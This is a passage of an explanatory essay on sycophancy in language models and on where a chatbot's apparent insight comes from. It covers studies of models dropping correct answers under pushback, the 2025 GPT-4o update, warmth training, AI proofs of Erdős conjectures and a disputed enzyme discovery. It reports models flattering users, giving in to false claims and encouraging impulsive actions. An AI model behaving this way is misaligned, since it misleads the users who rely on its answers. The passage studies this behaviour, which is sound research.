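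Naming a wrong option had a stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12 to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came after their answer. The OLMo-2 models gave up even the answers they were most confident in every time, and the released Llama and Mistral models did so nearly every time. A somewhat larger effect after the answer is defensible, because a user who still prefers B after seeing the model's answer may have a good reason, but the models should also have taken into account how strong the evidence for their own answer was.

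Qwen2.5 Instruct did better, giving up nearly all of the answers it was least certain of but only about a quarter of those it was most certain of. Post-training therefore doesn't necessarily remove the influence of certainty on whether a model keeps its answer.

The general pattern plausibly comes from the example conversations that developers use to train models. If users in those conversations object mainly when the assistant is wrong, a model will learn that an apology and a new answer usually follow an objection. The stability of base models is also less impressive than it seems, because models tend to repeat their own earlier output, right or wrong. The experiment covered only two turns and one-letter answers, and did not include models that reason before they answer.

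### Which stage of training adds it

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each main stage of training. Post-training began with example replies and continued with preference training. Two of the models then had a final stage that rewarded answers software can check.

The researchers used three tests. In "pushback", the user disputed correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the score is how often the model switched to a wrong answer. In "opinions", users described themselves and their beliefs before asking a disputed question with two possible answers, so 50% would be neutral. "Social" averages how often the model validated the user's emotions, avoided direct guidance and accepted the user's assumptions. All figures are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy.

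| Test | Model | Base | After examples | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 66 | 53 | 48 | 43 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59 | 51 | 45 | 46 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72 | 85 | 92 | 94 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
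| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 53 | 84 | 88 | 87 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 48 | 75 | 74 | 74 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's score on opinions, which rose 12 points in the final stage, where no human preferences were used. Two components of the social score, emotional validation and indirectness, rose sharply in all three models when they learned from example replies. The base models already tended to accept the user's assumptions, which is another component.

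The two studies seem to contradict each other on pushback, since Yang and colleagues' base models gave in more often than the final versions. Differences between the tests could explain this. Yang and colleagues' later rebuttals included justifications and citations, which give a text predictor something to continue, while Yao and colleagues' objection contained no argument. Yang and colleagues also had another model judge free-form answers, and base models' answers are often confused. The findings of other studies that Yao and colleagues cite also conflict. One found that small base models gave up their answers about half the time after a bare challenge, and another found that such behaviour grows mainly during preference training.

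Yang and colleagues looked for sycophancy inside the models by comparing their activations for two answers to each of 450 questions, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed. The average difference gave a direction for each model. Adding a multiple of this direction while SmolLM3 answered 20 new prompts raised its average sycophancy, as rated by another model, from 23 to 50 out of 100. Tülu 3's rating rose from 22 to 42, but OLMo 3's hardly changed. Subtracting the direction lowered the ratings by 5 to 11 points, although with so few prompts only OLMo 3's decrease is clearly more than noise.

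They then measured how strongly the training data activated this direction. In two of the three model families, example replies and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example replies as preference examples. The four datasets with the highest scores all consisted of example replies. They tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and named people, so the direction may partly represent friendly or personal writing instead of agreement.

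Preference training may still be a cause of sycophancy, for two further reasons. First, the replies it rewarded activated the direction more, on average, than the replies it rejected. Second, advanced chatbots that had already undergone preference training wrote many of the example replies, so a small open model could have learned sycophancy that originally came from human preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this, because the developers of those chatbots do not publish their training data.

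### The GPT-4o update

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt, its hidden instructions to the model, on Sunday night and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

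The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

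The formula for preference training shows how a mild bias in users' feedback can have a large effect. Suppose a model agrees with a questionable plan in 20% of its replies, and the new reward gives agreement a bonus equal to β, the penalty strength in that formula. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model agrees in about 40% of its replies.

Users had not suddenly begun to write different prompts, so conditioning alone cannot explain the change. The system prompt had told the model to match the user's "vibe", as Willison (2025) noted when he compared the old and new versions. OpenAI later said that this instruction had not caused the problem, though an employee had at first blamed the system prompt. Other observers reported that the instruction had been there for much longer. As a temporary measure, a new system prompt told the model to avoid flattery.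 OpenAI credits it with mitigating much of the harm, so a prompt could partly counteract what training had done.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. Sharma and colleagues' work had pointed to this danger, since people who enjoy agreement will reward it. Yang and colleagues' results do not rule it out, because their three models learned preferences from fixed sets of paired replies, not from ChatGPT users' clicks, and a different reward can have a different effect.

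### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to sound friendlier can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Their rewriting instructions, published in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to keep all factual details the same but express sympathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings.

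The researchers tested the models before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The rate of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from increases of 4.9 for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. When the user expressed sadness, the difference between the warm and original models was 11.9 points, and when the user stated a false belief, it was 11. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.)

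Fine-tuning itself did not cause the decline. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies, their error rates fell or stayed about the same, rising by 3 points at most. The warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

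Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warm language in human text often goes with avoiding contradiction, so training a model to be warm also makes it less likely to contradict the user. Similarly, training a model on insecure code changed its whole persona. The link between warmth and avoiding contradiction would explain why warm models agreed with false beliefs more often, but not fully why they made more mistakes when the user had stated no belief. A possible reason is that warm language suggests a friend more than an expert, and a friend is less likely to know the answer.

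### Repeating a false statement

Someone who makes the same claim 50 times provides little more evidence for it than someone who makes it once. A model that treated the repetitions as independent evidence would become far too confident in the claim. Even if each repetition multiplied the odds that the claim is true by only 1.2, 50 of them would multiply the odds by about 9,000.

In a 2026 article in Scientific Reports, Rodriguez and colleagues tested how models respond to repeated false statements. According to Financial Express, they gave seven models 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated each up to 50 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the statements least often, at a rate of 0.08%, and GPT-3.5 most often, at 12.3%. GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of the 100 statements, but after 50 repetitions it accepted 18. In 34 of its 100 conversations, it went back and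 forth between rejecting and accepting the statement.

All seven models are now old, and the low rates for most of them show that they did not simply count repetitions as evidence. (People are not immune either. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, collected 182 studies of the tendency to rate repeated statements as more truthful.)

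Kelley says in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, a news release from the researchers' university, that all of the models accepted false statements more readily on obscure topics. We would expect this, because a model that knows little about a topic favors its answer only slightly over the alternatives, so even weak pressure from the user can change it.

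Persuasion can sway a model far more than repetition can. Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that GPT-4o correctly answered only 27% of questions on a difficult knowledge test under sustained misleading persuasion.

### Getting a more independent answer

The simplest precaution is to ask a question without suggesting an answer. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, adding a wrong belief to the question increased errors in both the original and the warm models. Yao and colleagues' results suggest leaving out even a neutral mention of one option, since the mention alone made that option more likely.

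Attributing an opinion to someone else helps only if the model gives that person less weight than the user. A claim from an unreliable stranger had little more effect than a bare mention, but a professor's claim influenced several released models about as much as the user's own. Waiting to give an opinion until the model has answered doesn't help either, because the models gave in most often then. Starting a new conversation is safer. Rodriguez and colleagues showed seven models their own false affirmations in new conversations, and four of the models corrected every one.

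In a personal dispute, a user can describe the same events from the other person's side. The social test that Yang and colleagues used includes 1,591 pairs of stories told from opposite sides in this way. A model counts as sycophantic if it tells both people they did nothing wrong.

Developers can try to reduce sycophancy by changing the system prompt, as OpenAI did, or by adding a penalty for it to the reward. But a model that never changed its answers would also reject valid corrections, so the aim is a model that responds to reasons and reliable sources. Yao and colleagues found no model that did all three of the things they looked for: keep firm answers after an objection that gave no reason, give more weight to credible sources than to discredited ones, and take account of its own certainty. But each property appeared in at least some models, and the researchers saw no obvious reason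 why training could not combine them.

A model can still adapt to the user's style. A reply in the user's language, at a suitable length and level of difficulty, is easier to use. Blevins and colleagues cite research in which an appropriate style made conversations with chatbots more successful, but they also warn that people may trust a chatbot more when it adapts to them as another person would, even if its answers are unreliable.

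## Where does apparent insight come from?

A chatbot's reply can feel insightful for several reasons. It may contain relevant information that the user didn't know. It may restate the user's own idea in better words, or make a general statement that the user takes as personal. Occasionally it contains a new result that proves correct when checked. All of these can feel much the same to the user, so the feeling is poor evidence of which one occurred.

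### Knowledge the prompt brings out

Suppose the manager of two shops, who has never heard of Simpson's paradox, writes that the share of visitors who bought something rose in each shop last year but fell across the business, and asks how that is possible. The model may reply that this is Simpson's paradox, and that a larger share of visitors now go to the shop where they are less likely to buy. Statisticians have known about this effect for decades, but the manager has learned something true and useful. The manager's description made a passage about Simpson's paradox a likely continuation, even though it didn't include the term.

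People often try to get more knowledge out of a model by telling it that it is an expert. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this in *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy* (2025) by giving six models difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, engineering and law. Telling a model it was an expert in the question's subject made no significant difference to its accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler often made it less accurate.

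The latent-source account, in which a prompt shifts weight between possible kinds of author, can explain why assigning a role lowers accuracy more easily than it raises it. Suppose an expert would answer a question correctly 60% of the time and a non-expert 30%. A technical exam question might by itself give the expert a weight of 97%, for an expected accuracy of 59.1%. If the words "you are a physicist" multiply the odds of an expert by ten, accuracy rises only to 59.9%, because the expert already had nearly all the weight. If the words "you are a toddler" divide those original odds by a thousand, accuracy falls to about 31%.

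On this account, an expert role should help more when the question is vague or casual, at least with a base model. Post-training probably removes much of that benefit, because it teaches the model to answer like a knowledgeable assistant however the question is worded.

A role also can't supply a fact that the model lacks. If no source contains the opening date of a certain bridge, shifting weight between sources will produce it only by luck. Pasting a page from the town's archive into the prompt would let the model copy the date.

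### Ideas the user already had

A user who is unsure whether to leave a job might write two pages about it and mention four times, in passing, that the work no longer teaches them anything. The model replies that the real problem seems to be a lack of growth. This may be correct and may help the user decide, but all the evidence for it came from the user.

Information theory makes this point exact. Let U be the facts of the user's life, X the prompt and Y the reply. If the model has no other access to those facts, such as a stored memory of earlier conversations, the data-processing inequality applies:

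I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; X)

Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The reply can't contain more information about the user's life than the prompt did. If the model writes that the user's manager feels threatened by the user, it is relying on what people generally write about managers and whatever the user has said about this one.

However, the inequality doesn't measure how hard a conclusion is to draw. The axioms of arithmetic imply every theorem provable from them, yet a proof can take centuries to find. So an idea that was "already in the prompt" may be a paraphrase or a difficult inference. The shop example is somewhere in between, because the model combined the manager's figures with a general fact about averages.

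When a prompt states a theory and asks what the model thinks, apparent insight in the reply is usually closer to a paraphrase. Models tend to agree with users, and even mentioning an option makes them more likely to choose it. A reply that supports the user's theory with better arguments is therefore not an independent second opinion.

### What the reader adds

In the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them what seemed to be an individual assessment. All the assessments were identical, and Forer had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. The students rated the accuracy of their assessments at 4.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect.

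A sentence such as "you are often harder on yourself than on others" feels accurate because it is true of most people. Learning that a statement is true of a particular person provides only 0.07 bits of information if it is true of 95% of people, compared with 5.6 bits if it is true of 2%. The reader notices that the sentence fits but rarely asks how many other people it would fit.

Statements of this kind are likely continuations of a request for a personal reading, because horoscopes, self-help books and personality tests contain many of them. They also fit almost anyone, so a model can produce them with little information about the user. Unlike Forer, a chatbot can mix these general statements with details from the conversation. The details are accurate because the user supplied them, and they can make the general statements seem equally personal.

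High ratings alone can't separate a good description from a vague one. A fairer experiment would show each participant two descriptions written by the model, one about them and one about somebody else, and ask which is theirs. If the descriptions were vague, people would pick correctly about half the time. The model would also have to leave out details that would give the answer away, such as jobs and names.

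### How a model can beat its authors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, under certain assumptions, a model trained to imitate people can't do better than the best of them. They assume that the people answer the same kinds of question equally often. A perfectly trained model then gives each person the same weight, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best person's score.

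Lowering the temperature can make a model right more often than the authors it learned from. Suppose every author gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and ten different wrong answers 6% of the time each. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on their answers is also right 40% of the time. At 0.5, it is right 82% of the time, because squaring the probabilities reduces the small ones most. If it always chooses the most likely answer, it is always right. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among the authors.

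The vote also works for authors who each know only part of a field. Five specialists who are always right about their own subject and guess among four options on the others would each score 40% on a test that covers all five subjects equally. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and the other four spread their guesses evenly, so the right answer gets 40% of the combined probability and each wrong one gets 20%. Choosing the most likely answer again gives a perfect score.

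The authors' errors have to differ, though. If each author gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same popular misconception the other 60%, the most likely answer is always wrong, and a model that gives it does worse than any of the authors it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves, without giving them the rules or showing them the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300 and a third on games by players up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against a chess engine.

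At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above every player in their training data. The third did not outperform the players in its training data, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in that data. Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a small share of positions. This is what we would expect if players occasionally make serious mistakes that few others would make in the same position.

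Chatbots normally sample at higher temperatures than this, but preference training and rewards for correct answers can concentrate the probabilities in a similar way. Software can also take an explicit vote by collecting several answers and returning the most common one.

Even random drawing may be enough if the authors mostly write about what they know. In the example of the five specialists, the geologist would then write most of the answers to geology questions. Zhang and colleagues mention such Bayesian weighting as a possible route but do not analyse it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass the authors it learned from: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. In its experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped.

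### Joining facts that never appeared together

A vote can only select among answers that somebody already gives. A model can reach a conclusion that no author wrote by connecting facts from different texts. *Why think step by step?* (2023) explains why writing down the connecting steps helps, even though they add no outside information.

The paper's example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Many texts mention France together with Paris, and others describe the climate of Paris, but few connect the country's name directly with the capital's climate. If the climate depends on the country only through the city, then:

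p(climate | France) = Σ p(climate | city) × p(city | France)

The sum runs over all the cities that might be the capital. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.98 and, given Paris, gives an oceanic climate 0.95. Naming the city first then gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. A model that answered directly, with no training text linking France's capital to its climate, might fall back on how common oceanic climates are in general, perhaps 0.2. Once the model has written "the capital of France is Paris", it only has to predict the climate of Paris, for which it has plenty of training text.

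The paper proves that intermediate steps help in a simple case, a chain of variables in which only neighbours appear together in the training data. Its experiments used language models trained on artificial data with more complicated connections between variables. Intermediate steps improved the models' estimates only when the data was local, meaning each training example contained variables that directly influenced one another.

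A model could also produce a new hypothesis by combining findings from separate papers. One group of medical papers might report that a substance thins the blood, and another that thinner blood relieves a certain disease. The model could then suggest the substance as a treatment for the disease, even if no paper proposes it. But if any step in the reasoning is wrong, the suggestion may be wrong too.

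### Training on answers that software can check

Reasoning models now write such steps at length before they answer. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 as a series of hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks. Much of this behaviour comes from training in which a model attempts problems with known answers and receives a reward when software confirms that it is right. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that such training, applied to a base model without example solutions, raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

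Training with rewards from a reliable checker removes a weakness of the majority vote. If 60% of authors share a misconception, imitation makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, but the checker rewards only the right one. If a correct solution earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, then by the formula for training with rewards, the odds of a correct solution grow by a factor of exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, enough in theory to raise a correct solution's probability from 1% to over 99%.

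A solution earns a reward only if the model happens to write it during training. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that such training mainly makes existing solutions more likely, since base models given enough attempts could solve at least as many problems as the trained versions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a solution that turns up once in hundreds of attempts is little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Training also proceeds in many rounds, so a step that becomes common in one round could lead to a solution the model couldn't find before.

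More reasoning is not always better. *Think Less, Locally* also describes "overthinking", in which a model keeps reasoning after it has written enough to support its answer.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of whether a model can produce new results, because its training text contains no complete solution to copy. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of such problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, picking those he considered the most difficult and interesting of the ones still open in August 2026.

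Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which each model gets one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check. It has an offline collection of mathematics papers but no internet access. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

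Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more. The table covers all attempts at the five solved conjectures.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
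| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two have this property, and for n = 4 they are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has it, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 had brought the fraction down to about 22%. Astra proved that it can be made arbitrarily small if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

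The prompt contained the conjecture but no hint of how to refute it, so this result did not come from the prompt. If most mathematicians agreed with Erdős, the model could not have reached it by adopting the most common opinion either. Erdős had also suspected the opposite of what Astra proved about problem 74.

Differences between repeated attempts at the same problem also make recitation unlikely. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that the six solutions to problem 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also seem to contain three. The two solutions to problem 1 are essentially the same. Adamczewski and Bloom based these judgments on a first, superficial examination.

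The Lean check leaves very little doubt that the proofs are correct, but it can't measure their originality. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a small change to an old one. This fits an account in which a model proposes likely next steps, learned from earlier mathematics, while a long search and a strict checker remove the steps that fail. The account doesn't predict which problems such a search will solve.

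Astra made 172 further attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five per conjecture, without success. It may still be able to solve some of them. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

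Earlier announcements of AI proofs were harder to interpret. Companies reported their successes without their failures and often did not publish the prompts, so the mathematicians who used the models could have steered the search with their own ideas. The fixed budget and published rules remove most of this uncertainty for the 68 conjectures. But people still chose the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that choosing them is often the harder part of research.

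The benchmark will become less useful for this purpose as solutions enter the training text of new models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

### A disputed discovery in biology

Novelty is harder to establish when several people have been working with the same data. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that Claude had found an unknown system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene for a second protein, and a series of repeated DNA sequences.

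*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. They narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates, then to the 20 most promising. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the agents were told to look for unknown partner genes beside the enzymes, and their instructions did not mention repeats. One agent read a stretch of DNA as plain text, noticed repeats, and remarked that they might resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known method of gene editing. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and compared them with known systems.

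In the Anthropic preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues trace this observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The explanation is plausible, since language models are generally good at detecting repetition in text.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputed the claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. "It is essentially the same finding", he told CNN, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*,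 citing The New York Times, reports that Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022. He also says his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude later analysed. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's unpublished work.

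The match between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. The repeats are in public data, so two careful readers of the same sequences could easily both notice them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The agent's written record supports Anthropic's version because it shows a route from the raw DNA to the finding. It can't rule out a leak, since a model that had learned about the system in training might have been more likely to notice the repeats.

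Outsiders can't inspect Claude's training data, but researchers could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. They could also ask the current model about details in his manuscript that don't follow from public data. If it reproduced many of them, Anthropic's explanation would be hard to defend.

Even if Claude worked independently, the finding is less new than the announcement suggested. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had already described such an enzyme in one virus, along with a non-coding stretch of DNA beside its gene. Claude's contribution was to recognize the repeats and connect them with the neighbouring gene.

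Anybody with the sequences can confirm that the repeats exist, and Anthropic's first experiments indicate that the virus produces short RNAs from them. But nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The biologist Aaron Engelhart told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and did not demonstrate gene editing.

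### Testing an insight

The strongest test of a chatbot's idea is to check it against something outside the conversation. The shop manager can count the visitors to each shop in both years. An interpretation of a colleague's behaviour is harder to check, but the user can work out what the colleague would do next only if it were true, then see whether the colleague does it. Asking the same model whether it is sure is a poor substitute, because it may change its answer only because the user seems to doubt it.

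A personal description should be more accurate for its subject than for other people. To test this, the user can have the model describe a friend too, remove the obvious details from both descriptions, and ask someone who knows both people to guess which description is whose.

Resampling, or sending the same prompt in several new conversations, is quicker. It can expose a baseless interpretation as well as an invented birthday. If ten replies give ten different meanings for a dream, there is no reason to believe the first one. Agreement is less conclusive, because a strong hint in the prompt or a popular misconception can produce the same idea every time. Disagreement also doesn't count against a result that has passed an independent check. For example, Astra's proof of the conjecture in problem 548 is correct even though only one of its three attempts succeeded.

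Users can test whether an idea came from them by removing the hint from the prompt. Suppose a café owner suspects that a new coffee supplier is driving customers away, and asks a model whether this could explain falling sales. The owner can then start again with the sales figures and a list of everything that changed that year, leaving out the suspicion. If nine out of ten replies named the supplier as the cause with the hint and only one in ten does without it, the theory came mostly from the question. Asking about a different possible cause, such as the new opening hours, would show how easily the model follows any suggestion.

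Leaving out the theory may not remove the hint entirely, because the choice of facts can also suggest an answer. If the owner describes the coffee at length and barely mentions the opening hours, the description still points to the supplier. Having somebody else write the description helps. The user cannot remove a hint in the training data, such as the one Mestre suspects. Avoiding it requires a question that nobody had answered when the model's training ended, which is why the Erdős conjectures are a cleaner test than the enzymes.
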